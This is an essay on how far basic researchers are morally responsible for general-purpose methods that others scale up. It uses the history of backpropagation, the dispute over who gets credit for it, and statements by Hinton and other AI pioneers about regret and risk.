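# The moral responsibility of basic researchers for general-purpose methods that others scale up

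## What does it mean to hold a researcher responsible for what others build?

The question of basic researchers' moral responsibility is how much blame or credit they bear for what others later make with their discoveries. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies tools such as ChatGPT, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he consoled himself over possible misuse with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (reported in Fortune, 2023). Whether that excuse is any good depends on what "responsible" means, and people use the word for several different things.

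The hardest cases involve a general-purpose method, meaning a technique with many uses its inventor did not choose. Backpropagation is the standard example. It trains a neural network by working backwards from the error in the network's output to find how much each internal connection contributed, so that a programmer can adjust the connections to reduce the error. The procedure is not specific to any subject, so it can train a network to read X-rays or to pick out faces in a crowd. Here, an inventor is a researcher who first finds, proves or makes usable such a method, and several people may share the role. A deployer is a person or organisation that scales the method up, builds products on it or puts it to use. The same person can be both.

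Basic and applied research are hard to separate, which makes it hard to say that responsibility starts where "basic" research by inventors ends and "applied" research by deployers begins. A new training method is basic in the sense that its inventor may have no product in mind, but it is also a tool that other people can use as soon as they have read the paper. Funding blurs the distinction further. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of the US Department of Defense's calls for AI research proposals, describes the distinction as a "flexible tether" between the military and the universities. It argues that calls for basic research may make it easier for academics to avoid thinking of their work as aimed at lethal ends, while still enlisting them in a military agenda. Grant calls record what a funder hopes for, so they are weak evidence of what any particular researcher knew or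 intended, but they make it hard to believe that the label "basic" settles who is responsible by itself.

### Causal, moral and forward-looking responsibility

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they were among its causes, whether or not they are to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that anyone should blame them for it. Sartorio (2004) remarks in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that everyone causes many things they could not possibly have foreseen. The inventor of a training method is among the causes of every product that relies on it, and so are the inventor's schoolteachers.

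Moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses as its main example John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, so that she falls and breaks an arm. John is to blame for her injury if he knew what the button did, saw Mary there and had no good reason to press it, but he may well not be if he thought it was a light switch.

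Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to something from now on. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) gives the example of the director of a public transport company, who has to see to it that passengers travel safely. That means hiring qualified drivers, buying safe vehicles and having mechanics inspect them. If a storm then causes an accident, the director may still have done everything the duty required. The duty also doesn't depend on past fault, since the director has it from the first day in the job. People often call this duty "moral responsibility" as well, which is one reason arguments about scientists go unresolved. One speaker means that a researcher is to blame for something, the other that the researcher ought to do something about it, and they can both be right or both be wrong.

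The two are connected. *The Food Warden*, a study of how people share out responsibility for safety in synthetic biology, points out that failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility is one way of doing wrong, and so of becoming blameworthy later. The connection is looser in the other direction. Van de Poel and Sand think that helping to cause a problem is probably not enough on its own to oblige a person to deal with it, although it can count alongside the seriousness of the problem and the person's special ability to help.

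### The conditions for blame

Philosophers differ on how many conditions must be met to hold someone responsible for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. *Gone with the Wind*, which deals with contamination from genetically modified crops, lists five, including wrongdoing. Four are enough for the inventor's case. A person is to blame for a harm if they contributed causally to it, knew enough about what they were doing, had enough control over it, and had no justification.

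Some philosophers dispute even the causal condition. Sartorio imagines two workers in separate rooms of a chemical plant who can prevent an explosion only if both press their buttons at the same moment. Each independently decides to keep reading a magazine. Given what the other did, neither could have stopped the explosion. Sartorio argues that neither worker's failure caused it, yet both are responsible for it. This is a minority view. The usual view, that responsibility requires causation, does little to excuse inventors, because they acted and the later products descend from what they did.

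Knowledge is more difficult, because philosophers disagree about how precisely John has to know what he is doing and what might come of it. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that John must have believed that Mary might break her arm. Others, such as John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. The strict standard would excuse almost every inventor, because hardly anyone who publishes a training method can picture a particular fraud or weapon decades ahead. The loose standard would excuse almost none, because anyone can guess that somebody will use a powerful technique badly. That standard seems too broad, since the same guess holds for steel and printing. A workable test presumably lies in between, and requires that the inventor could have foreseen a fairly definite kind of harm with a fairly definite likelihood.

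On control, van de Poel and Sand follow Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who require that the act came from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, and that the outcome depended on the act in the right way. This is less demanding than requiring that the person could have acted otherwise. Researchers usually meet the first condition easily, since nobody forces them to publish, but the second is harder to meet because what happens after publication depends on many other people.

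Justifying an act that risks harm means giving a good reason for it. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, compares two drivers who speed through a city, one to get a badly injured passenger to hospital and the other for fun. Both impose a risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, but only the first has a good reason. An inventor who expects large benefits from a method can also claim to have a good reason, and may be right even if some harm was predictable.

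### Recklessness and negligence

Few people think the inventors of general-purpose methods meant any harm, so any blame would be for side effects. Douglas takes her definitions of recklessness and negligence from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but through their own fault.

In her example, someone sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush, and the fire spreads beyond the property. If it never occurred to them to think about how to control the fire, they were negligent, because the risk was obvious. If they saw the risk, decided not to care and lit the fire anyway, they were reckless. The damage is the same in both cases, and the only difference is what the person thought beforehand.

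On Feinberg's account, a person can be negligent not only through absent-mindedness but also by weighing a risk too hastily, refusing to look at how large it is, or considering it conscientiously and judging badly. The usual standard is what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Douglas argues that these standards apply to scientists as they do to everyone else.

That measure is harder to apply when the thing is new. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on computing describes a programmer who invented a computer worm, a program that copies itself, and released it on the internet as an experiment. It multiplied much faster than he had expected and got out of control. Today "I didn't expect that" would be a poor excuse, but hardly anyone had experience with worms then, so it is debatable whether a reasonable programmer would have known better. Inventors of new methods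 are often in the same position, because few people have experience with something new.

Zimmerman and others make a more radical argument about negligence, which implies that most carelessness is blameless. Suppose John mistook the treadmill button for a light switch because he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread. He seems to be to blame for his ignorance, and therefore for the injury to Mary's arm. Zimmerman and others reply that John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. By the same reasoning, all blame must trace back to a moment when someone knowingly did wrong. Critics find this far too lenient, because a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food does seem blameworthy. Ordinary practice and the law both support the critics. If Zimmerman were right, however, an inventor who never thought about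 misuse would usually be blameless, even if the danger was obvious.

### The act, the outcome and the wrong

A person can be to blame for an act without being to blame for its outcome. Sartorio describes two people who fire at the same man at the same moment. Only one shooter's bullet reaches him and kills him. The other shooter is responsible for trying to kill him but not for his death. Similarly, a researcher might be reckless in publishing something dangerous even if nobody ever uses it.

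Some philosophers deny that outcomes matter to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on moral responsibility, Andrew Khoury holds that people are blameworthy only for the quality of their willings, not for what follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* attribute a similar position to Zimmerman, who holds that even foreseen consequences add nothing to the blame for deciding to do wrong. On this view, an inventor would be no more to blame if a method led to ten thousand harmful products than if it led to one. Blame would depend only on the decision to develop and publish the method, given what the inventor believed at the time. The more common view is that a person responsible for an act can also be responsible for its results, if they could and should have foreseen them.

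Acting wrongly is different again. When John presses the button thinking it is a light switch, he does something objectively wrong, because he injures Mary for no good reason, but his ignorance may excuse him. An excuse blocks blame for a wrong act, whereas a justification means the act was not wrong. Hinton called his defence an excuse. Strictly speaking, that implies he did something wrong, though he was presumably not using the word in its philosophical sense.

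### What each defence denies

The usual defences of inventors deny different things, and a simple invented case makes this easier to see.

1. A researcher publishes a method for training neural networks.
2. Other researchers improve it, so that it works on much larger networks.
3. A company uses the improved method to train a system that imitates voices.
4. A fraudster uses the system to imitate a man's voice and talks his mother out of her savings.

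A researcher at the start of the chain who pleads ignorance denies only the knowledge condition. This plea is most believable from the researcher and much less so from the company, which has heard what its system can do. The fraudster cannot make it at all. The plea fails if the ignorance was itself negligent, and it does not excuse any further work on the method once the researcher has heard about cloned voices.

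The researcher might say instead that the fraudster freely chose to commit the fraud. The fraudster is then an intervening agent, someone whose free and informed choice comes between another person's act and the harm. This defence challenges the causal condition, and to some extent the control condition, because the outcome was not up to the researcher. Even a researcher who had predicted the fraud in detail could use it. In the strong form of the defence, the claim is that the fraudster's free choice completely breaks the connection between the researcher's act and the harm. In a weaker form, the claim is that the researcher only enabled the harm, by making it possible for someone else to do it, and that enabling harm is less bad than doing it.

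Hinton's replacement excuse is that the researcher's act made no difference, because someone else would otherwise have published the method and the mother would still have lost her savings. A researcher can offer this excuse while admitting that they knew about the danger and contributed to the harm.

But making a difference was not among the four conditions, and some cases suggest it should not be. Van de Poel and Sand discuss one in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour some of a substance into a lake. Two people's shares are enough to poison it, so the lake would still have been poisoned if any one of the three had held back. Van de Poel and Sand are inclined to hold all three equally responsible. They suggest a looser test, which a person meets if their act would have made the difference in at least one possible scenario, for instance if only one of the others had poured.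 An inventor would easily meet this test, which Van de Poel and Sand admit may be too weak.

The replacement excuse is also available to everyone in the chain. The company can use it if other companies were about to train similar systems, and the fraudster can use it if other fraudsters had the mother's telephone number. It looks more defensible as a justification, because if the harm was coming anyway, publishing added little risk of its own, and the good the method might do can more easily justify a small added risk. This justification depends on a factual claim about how likely a replacement was and how soon one would have arrived.

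## Who invented backpropagation, who scaled it up, and what do they say about their part?

Backpropagation is a good case for testing these defences because many of the people in its history have talked about what they did. Several of them found the method independently. Most of the money, hardware and products came decades later from other people, although Hinton was involved in nearly every stage.

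### How backpropagation works

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each connection multiplies whatever passes through it by a number called its weight. The difficulty in training is knowing which weights to change and by how much.

Two weights in a row are enough to show the method. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 2, and the right answer (the target) is 2.

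1. Going forwards, the first weight turns the input into 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second turns that into 0.5 × 2 = 1. The output is too low by 1.
2. The programmer needs a single number for how bad this is, the loss. Here it is half the squared error, ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5. The loss changes with the output at a rate of output minus target, which is −1, so raising the output would lower the loss.
3. Going backwards, the second weight multiplies a signal of 0.5, so the loss changes with that weight at a rate of −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. This rate is the weight's gradient.
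4. The first weight affects the output only through the second, which doubles its effect. Its gradient is −1 × 2 × 1 = −2, where the final 1 is the input.
5. Each weight then moves in the direction that lowers the loss, by its gradient times a small number, the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 2 to 2.05. The output is now 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435.

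Another step brings the output to about 1.70, and further steps bring it closer to 2. The first weight moves four times as far as the second because changing it affects the output four times as much.

Multiplying rates along a path like this is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Backpropagation applies the rule in an order that avoids repeating work. The −1 from the output is used for both weights, and in a deeper network each layer reuses results already computed for the layer after it. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network to see whether the loss falls, which takes a separate run for every weight. Backpropagation gets all the gradients in one backward pass, and according to Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), that pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Without that saving,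 nobody could train a network with a trillion weights.

In larger networks, each unit passes its total through a curved function between layers, because a stack of plain multiplications can do no more than a single one. The curve must have a usable slope, since the backward pass multiplies by it. Early researchers mostly used units that were either fully on or fully off, which have no usable slope. This probably helps explain why they missed the method. Bernard Widrow, who tried for years in the 1960s to train two layers at once, said later that his group would have given their eye teeth for something like backpropagation. Liu, whose essay *backstory of backpropagation* draws on interviews with the pioneers, is still puzzled that none of them found it.

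### Who found it

Control engineers had most of the mathematics of backpropagation by the early 1960s, though they weren't trying to train neural networks. They were working out how to steer things like aircraft using as little fuel or time as possible. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the core of the method to Soviet work on optimal control from around 1960, and Stuart Dreyfus derived a simplified version in 1962 using only the chain rule.

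Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, explicitly described the efficient general method in his 1970 master's thesis, with computer code. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in long calculations, and he didn't mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish, and hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s, although he published related work in English in 1976. Liu says he has "priority but no paternity".

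Paul Werbos, a graduate student at Harvard, worked out backpropagation around 1971 while trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. His examiners first doubted that it would work, then said it would work but was too simple for a Harvard thesis. He asked Marvin Minsky, one of the leading figures in AI, to back him. Minsky refused because biologists held that neurons were on-off devices, and he thought nobody would believe two outsiders who disagreed. Werbos finally got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism that its creator, a political scientist, hoped would help predict war and peace. Much of this comes from a 1993 interview with Werbos, and his examiners may have remembered it differently.

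Werbos's doctorate didn't bring him readers. In 1975 he lent his thesis to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, and it got buried under other papers on Kanal's desk. Kanal later wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned neural networks. Werbos went on to work for the US government. By his account, officials there delayed reports that contained the method because they disliked his findings about their forecasting models. In his survey, Schmidhuber identifies a paper Werbos published in 1981 as the first efficient application of the method to neural networks.

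David Parker described backpropagation in an invention report at Stanford in 1982 and in a technical report at MIT in 1985, so people date his work differently. Yann LeCun, then a student in Paris, published a closely related learning procedure in French in 1985. The textbook *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) lists LeCun with Linnainmaa, Werbos and the 1986 group as inventors who arrived at the method more or less simultaneously. Their work spans sixteen years, so "simultaneously" is a fair description only of the work from the 1980s.

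David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982. He had been trying to extend Widrow's rule for training a single layer, and realised only afterwards that he was computing gradients. Hinton told him it wouldn't work, because he thought the network would get stuck at a mediocre solution. Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, another kind of trainable network, which he had helped invent. He spent more than a year trying to make Boltzmann machines train well before he gave up and returned to Rumelhart's idea. None of the students in his group would program it, so he did it himself over a weekend.

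Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper in *Nature* in 1986. Their main addition was a demonstration, which Hinton described on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*. He turned the facts in some family trees into 112 statements, each linking one person to another by a relationship. He trained a network on 104 of them to predict the second person from the first person and the relationship, and kept the other eight to test it. The network represented each person by six numbers, and Hinton found that these stood for nationality, generation and branch of the family. None of these had been given to the network. One of the journal's referees later told him that this example had persuaded them to accept the paper.

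Rumelhart was relaxed about the earlier inventors. He counted at least three independent discoveries and conceded that his group perhaps should have searched harder for earlier work. A set of textbooks he published with James McClelland at about the same time spread the method widely. Hinton withdrew as a co-author of those books at the last minute because he still thought Boltzmann machines were the future.

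All of these people have some claim to have invented backpropagation, but some did more than others to cause what followed. Deep learning would probably have developed in much the same way if Linnainmaa had never written his thesis, because the people who built the field had not read it. Researchers took up the 1986 paper. Being first is therefore a poor guide to causal responsibility, even though most arguments about credit are about who was first.

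### The dispute over credit

In 2019 Hinton won the Honda Prize, and Honda announced in a press release that he had created a number of technologies, "including the backpropagation algorithm". Schmidhuber, who directed a Swiss AI laboratory, replied in April 2020 with a 6,300-word critique. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Schmidhuber counted six false or misleading attributions in the press release and partly blamed Hinton, whose best-known publications had left out earlier work.

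Hinton answered on Reddit the same week. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," he wrote. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the 1986 paper didn't cite them because its authors didn't know about them. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he said made it popular. He called it a rare case in which "an academic feels he has got too much credit for something".

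Schmidhuber and Hinton hardly disagree about the facts. Schmidhuber's own survey credits the 1986 paper with contributing significantly to the method's popularity and with demonstrating useful internal representations. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) summarises a 2018 interview in which Hinton said that many people invented backpropagation before him. The two men disagree mainly about professional courtesy and prizes. Schmidhuber wrote in 2015 that the inventor should get credit for inventing and the populariser for popularising, and that anyone who reinvents something should say so on finding out. This principle is reasonable, though Schmidhuber is hardly neutral, since he thinks the field has neglected his own work too.

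The argument resumed when Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, although the prize was largely for Boltzmann machines. The neural network theorist Stephen Grossberg, in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, objected that Shun'ichi Amari, Werbos and Parker had all developed backpropagation before Hinton. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, saw the dispute as a sign of a deeper problem with how society rewards innovation.

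Hinton disclaims inventing backpropagation but takes credit for making it popular, which is the part most closely connected to the products that came later. If credit for popularising a method is separate from credit for inventing it, blame should be separate too, and in that case Hinton has more to answer for than Linnainmaa does.

### From two graphics cards to ChatGPT

For about twenty years after 1986, backpropagation worked well only on small problems. LeCun trained networks to read handwritten digits, but most computer vision researchers said this was not real vision. Hinton told Mitchell that he and his colleagues had solved more than they realised in the 1980s, and that they had mainly lacked data and computing power.

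The computing power came from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games. They do many small calculations at once, which suits neural networks. A former student told Hinton about them around 2006. In 2009 Hinton told about a thousand people at a conference that anyone doing machine learning should buy Nvidia's GPUs, because they made programs run about thirty times faster. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company declined.

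Speech recognition came first. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that neural networks could do part of the job slightly better than the existing technology. This was possible partly because DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for large collections of recorded speech. Research groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google switched to neural networks, and by 2012 Google's engineers had put the technology into Android phones. Hinton's own group had relied largely on public money. The University of Toronto's *In his words* records an October 2024 press conference at which he said that the advances in neural networks came from basic, curiosity-driven research and praised Canada's main research council for funding it.

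AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, was the turning point for the wider world. Fei-Fei Li had assembled the data, a huge set of labelled photographs called ImageNet. LeCun saw that a neural network could win, but nobody in his laboratory would take on the project. Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's, also saw this and pushed for it. Another student, Alex Krizhevsky, wrote the code and ran it in his bedroom on two Nvidia GPUs that Hinton had bought him. Hinton contributed some refinements to the design. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right answer about 15% or 16% of the time, compared with about 25% for the best rival systems. Within about a year, Andrew Zisserman, until then one of the critics, had a group building better networks than AlexNet.

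Companies now wanted to hire the three of them. They had no idea what they were worth, so they set up a company just to sell it, and held an auction in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind took part, and each bid had to raise the price by at least a million dollars. They stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google, although Baidu was still interested, because Hinton had enjoyed a summer at Google and wanted to work with Jeff Dean there.

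After that, people with far more money made the decisions. At Google, Sutskever and others built networks that turned one sequence of words into another, which proved important for machine translation. In Montreal, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets a network weigh earlier words by how much they matter for the word it is producing. In 2017 a team made up mostly of Google researchers published the transformer, which relies on attention and can process all the words in a passage at once. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia GPUs. Some of the ingredients were older, and Schmidhuber has pointed to similar ideas in his own work from the early 1990s. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, credits the 2017 team with finding a combination of parts, training recipe and hardware-friendly design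 that worked on real text. Backpropagation trains transformers, as it trained AlexNet, but Hinton did not co-write the 2017 paper.

Sutskever had left Google by then to help found OpenAI. Its researchers chose to make transformers much bigger and train them on much more text. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained it on a computer cluster supplied by Microsoft, which had agreed a year earlier to invest a billion dollars in the company. Large language models like GPT-3 learn by predicting the next word, which is roughly what Hinton's network did with the family trees. Hinton has called that network a "tiny language model". It had 104 training examples, and he puts the figure for modern models at about a trillion.

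OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By Hinton's account, the company took Google's work on transformers, put a nicer interface on it, and realised that a fraction of a million examples of human feedback would make the model behave much better. Google had been slower to release a chatbot, and Hinton suspects that it didn't want to undermine its search business, though he says this is a guess and not inside information. He thinks Google more or less had to follow once Microsoft had teamed up with OpenAI. If he is right, a few companies, driven by competition, determined when hundreds of millions of people would get chatbots, without consulting the inventors of backpropagation.

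In the invented case of the cloned voice, Hinton would be not only the researcher who published the training method, but also one of those who improved it and an employee of a company that used it. He told Vassilis Galanos, who interviewed him in June 2024 for a history of AI at Edinburgh, that he had worked at Google half-time from 2013 to 2023. The defence "other people made those choices" therefore applies much better to his work in 1986 than to his work after 2012, when he sold his expertise to a company that was already turning his group's research into products. His job there doesn't make him answerable for everything Google sold in those years, and he doesn't claim to have decided what it released.

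### What Hinton says about his part

Hinton gave his "normal excuse" in May 2023, as he was leaving Google. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reports that Hinton also called the company a "proper steward" of the technology and said that companies should not scale it up further until they understood whether they could control it. He had not signed an open letter that March calling for a halt to the development of more advanced systems. According to Prakash, Hinton left so that he could speak freely about the dangers. A year later, Hinton told Galanos that he had left because he was old and had used the opportunity to give a warning.

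Hinton gave a different defence in December 2024, when he was in Stockholm to collect the Nobel Prize. CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he denied feeling guilty regret, which he defined as regretting something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said. He added that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the most capable people, was coming faster than he had thought, and that he wished he had thought about safety earlier.

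Hinton gave the fullest version a year later, when an interviewer asked whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into such a dangerous situation. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) reports that he had expected AI to be mainly good, especially for productivity and health care. "I wasn't very aware of the risks, and so I don't feel guilty," he said, though he did feel a bit of regret that AI was arriving too fast for people to work out how to live with it. He also said that a large number of people had developed AI together, and that stories crediting one person are nearly always nonsense in science. Without him, he said, "things might have been delayed a week or two", whereas science would have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein.

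Hinton's notion of guilty regret is narrower than ordinary blame. It covers people who knew they were doing wrong, which includes the reckless but not the negligent. He comes close to raising the question of negligence himself when he says he wishes he had thought about safety earlier. Whether he was negligent depends on what a reasonable researcher would have thought about, and when. The answer may well be different for 1986, when his network had 104 training examples, and for the 2010s, when Google was paying him. He told Mitchell that he only fully appreciated the threat from superintelligence at the beginning of 2023.

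Hinton was probably being modest when he said "a week or two", not making an estimate. Some of the history supports him. Werbos, Parker and LeCun had backpropagation or something close to it, LeCun wanted to enter the ImageNet contest, and Zisserman's group caught up within about a year. But Hinton also told Mitchell that hardly anyone believed in neural networks before 2012. He named LeCun, Bengio, Schmidhuber and himself, mentioned a few others, and said that MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had nobody. The good students who believed in them had few places to go, which is how he came to teach Sutskever, Krizhevsky, Dahl and Mohamed. Losing one of its main teachers would presumably have delayed such a small field by more than two weeks.

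He has since become more pessimistic about the outcome. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). The following month, TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it* (2026) took its title from his remark. He also warned that it might take a major catastrophe before governments regulate AI properly, though he thought there was still time.

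The remark is consistent with what he said in Stockholm, because a person can think that a decision was reasonable given what they knew and also that the world would be better if nobody had made it. But in 2023 he was consoling himself about "bad actors" who might misuse a valuable technology. If, as the remark suggests, AI as a whole may have been a mistake, he can no longer assume that its benefits justify the risk, and his excuses depend more on what he didn't know and on the claim that others would have done it anyway.

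### What the other inventors say

Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, have come to opposite conclusions. Unlike Hinton, Bengio signed the March 2023 letter. He told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt lost over his life's work and would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. Hinton also wishes he had thought about safety earlier, but Bengio says more about what he would have done differently.

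LeCun doesn't think there is much in his part to excuse. In June 2023 he dismissed the idea that AI would threaten humanity as ridiculous. Hinton told Galanos that LeCun thinks people will be able to make superintelligent AI do what they want because they are the ones building it. Hinton disagrees. Their dispute is about what will happen, and they could settle it without agreeing about the ethics of research. LeCun also took on a second role in 2013, when he joined Facebook to set up its AI laboratory.

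Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed much of reinforcement learning, another general-purpose method, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. OpenAI used a form of it to improve ChatGPT's behaviour using human feedback. Sutton is the least apologetic of the group. In a 2023 talk, he argued that AI will eventually succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. On that view, even the outcome Hinton fears most is not clearly a harm that anyone would deserve blame for.

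Barto is more critical, but he directs his criticism at the companies. When he and Sutton won the Turing Award in March 2025, he told the *Financial Times* that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was bad engineering practice, and compared it to testing a bridge by letting people use it. He said engineers had developed ways to limit the harm technology does, and he didn't see AI companies following them. He faults the decision to release a product before testing it properly. The inventor of a learning method doesn't make that decision unless, like Hinton and LeCun, they also went to work for a company that does.

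## What could the inventors have foreseen?

Hinton pleads ignorance when he says he "wasn't very aware of the risks", but ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to know about the risks. Some eminent scientists have denied that researchers have any such duty. Others accept it but disagree about how much a researcher could have foreseen by investigating.

### The case against looking ahead

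Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, gave the best-known argument against the duty in his 1947 essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility*. Understanding nature takes everything a scientist has, he wrote, so limits on tools or subject matter were "unthinkable". He thought knowledge was so valuable to society that scientists should be free of responsibility for its consequences. He said of the atomic bomb, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there" (quoted in Jalloh, 2024, *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*).

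J. Robert Oppenheimer, Bridgman's former student, had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and he did feel guilty. But in a 1947 lecture, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), he doubted that looking ahead would achieve much. He said that no scientist can hope to evaluate what research will eventually do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. In his view, telling scientists to take responsibility for the results was little more than telling them to be "properly uncomfortable".

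Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist at University College London, argued in *Ethics don't come into it*, a column for The Independent, that scientific knowledge is value-free. It is neither good nor bad, he wrote, that the earth is not at the centre of the universe. On this view, only people who apply knowledge can be to blame for harm. According to The Irish Times' *Scientist warns against placing curbs on research*, he told an audience in Dublin that scientists' one responsibility is to make their knowledge public, with some indication of how reliable it is.

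Wolpert's example is a fact about the universe that nobody can do much with, whereas backpropagation is a procedure, so knowing it means knowing how to do something. Even facts can be hard to separate from their applications. The philosopher John Forge points out in *Outcomes of Scientific Research* (2008) that a clockmaker relies on the same relation between a pendulum's length and the time it takes to swing that Galileo studied. Forge concludes that pure and applied research differ in their aims but not in their content. Hinton's family-tree network was both an experiment on how knowledge might be represented and, as he says himself, a tiny language model.

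Bridgman didn't entirely live by his own argument. As Jalloh recounts, he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under very high pressure for the Manhattan Project, and his work contributed to the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In March 1946, before nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the possibility of a test making the ocean explode. He worried that if it didn't explode, and the public later learned that scientists had taken the chance on a weak argument, people might turn against science and suppress it. This concerned him more than the explosion, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men". His priorities were strange, but he was certainly looking ahead and expected his colleagues to do so.

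Jalloh defends Bridgman by saying that Bridgman objected only to society imposing duties on scientists, not to scientists taking them on voluntarily or acting as concerned citizens. This makes Bridgman's view more consistent, but much less useful as an excuse. If a physicist has the ordinary duties of a citizen, those include a duty not to be negligent.

### Douglas's reply

Douglas replies to Bridgman by asking when a job can release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer who learns about a client's past crime doesn't have to report it, even though other people would have to. This exemption is acceptable because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Scientists could claim a similar exemption if knowledge mattered more than anything else, or if somebody else had the job of thinking about the consequences.

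Scientists have to weigh knowledge against other goods, because people will not sacrifice everything for it. Controlled experiments on people might be the only way to learn everything about how a chemical affects the body, but parents would not hand over their children for them.

A weaker version of Bridgman's argument survives this. On this version, knowledge may not outrank everything, but science does so much good that leaving scientists alone is better on the whole. This is plausible for most research, and Douglas agrees that the vast majority of research programmes should continue. But it is a claim about the average, and somebody still has to notice when a particular project is an exception.

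Douglas thinks scientists have to consider the consequences of their research themselves, because nobody outside can do it for them. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, physicists on the project worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Bethe worked through the physics and found that it couldn't happen. Hardly anyone else could have thought of the question, let alone answered it. Outsiders also can't judge many smaller choices, such as how to interpret awkward data, because these never appear in the published paper.

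The example is a little too convenient, because setting fire to the atmosphere would have been an accident in the experiment itself, which physicists were the right people to assess. They had no special ability to predict what governments would do with a working bomb. Similarly, Rumelhart and Hinton knew better than anyone whether their network was learning, but a detective might have been better at guessing how criminals would use it. Douglas's later article in Upworthy Science, *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, partly deals with this by suggesting that scientists draw on experts from other disciplines. The scientists still have to seek that advice, because at first only they know there is anything to ask about.

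The last step of her argument is about autonomy. If scientists handed the job of considering the consequences to somebody else, the overseers would have to follow each project at every stage and have the authority to change it. An ethics board's approval at the start would not be enough, because research is unpredictable. Scientists would then lose the freedom that Bridgman was trying to protect, so they can't reasonably demand to keep it without considering the consequences themselves. This seems right, and it applies especially to the inventors of backpropagation, who chose their own problems and for years ignored almost everyone's advice about them.

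### What a reasonable researcher would see

If researchers have to look ahead, they are usually expected to foresee what a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this standard may be easier to apply to scientists than to the public. Scientists belong to close-knit communities and routinely discuss what their work might lead to, so it should be possible to find out what a particular researcher ought to have foreseen. She adds that scientists may not be used to thinking about the full range of consequences.

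The evidence suggests that this reservation matters. *I am Primarily Paid for Publishing…* reports discussions among life scientists in which the head of a research group said that consequences were often so hard to anticipate that "we have no reason to think about this". Some younger researchers disagreed, and one told the others that they couldn't just wash their hands. A participant in the workshops described in *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications* found it sobering that biotechnologists at one university didn't see such thinking as their job at all. Many of the academics interviewed for *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* thought that concerns about safety far in the future should not hold back exploration. These are small groups, and none of them worked on neural networks, but they show that a community can talk constantly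 about its work without discussing the possible consequences.

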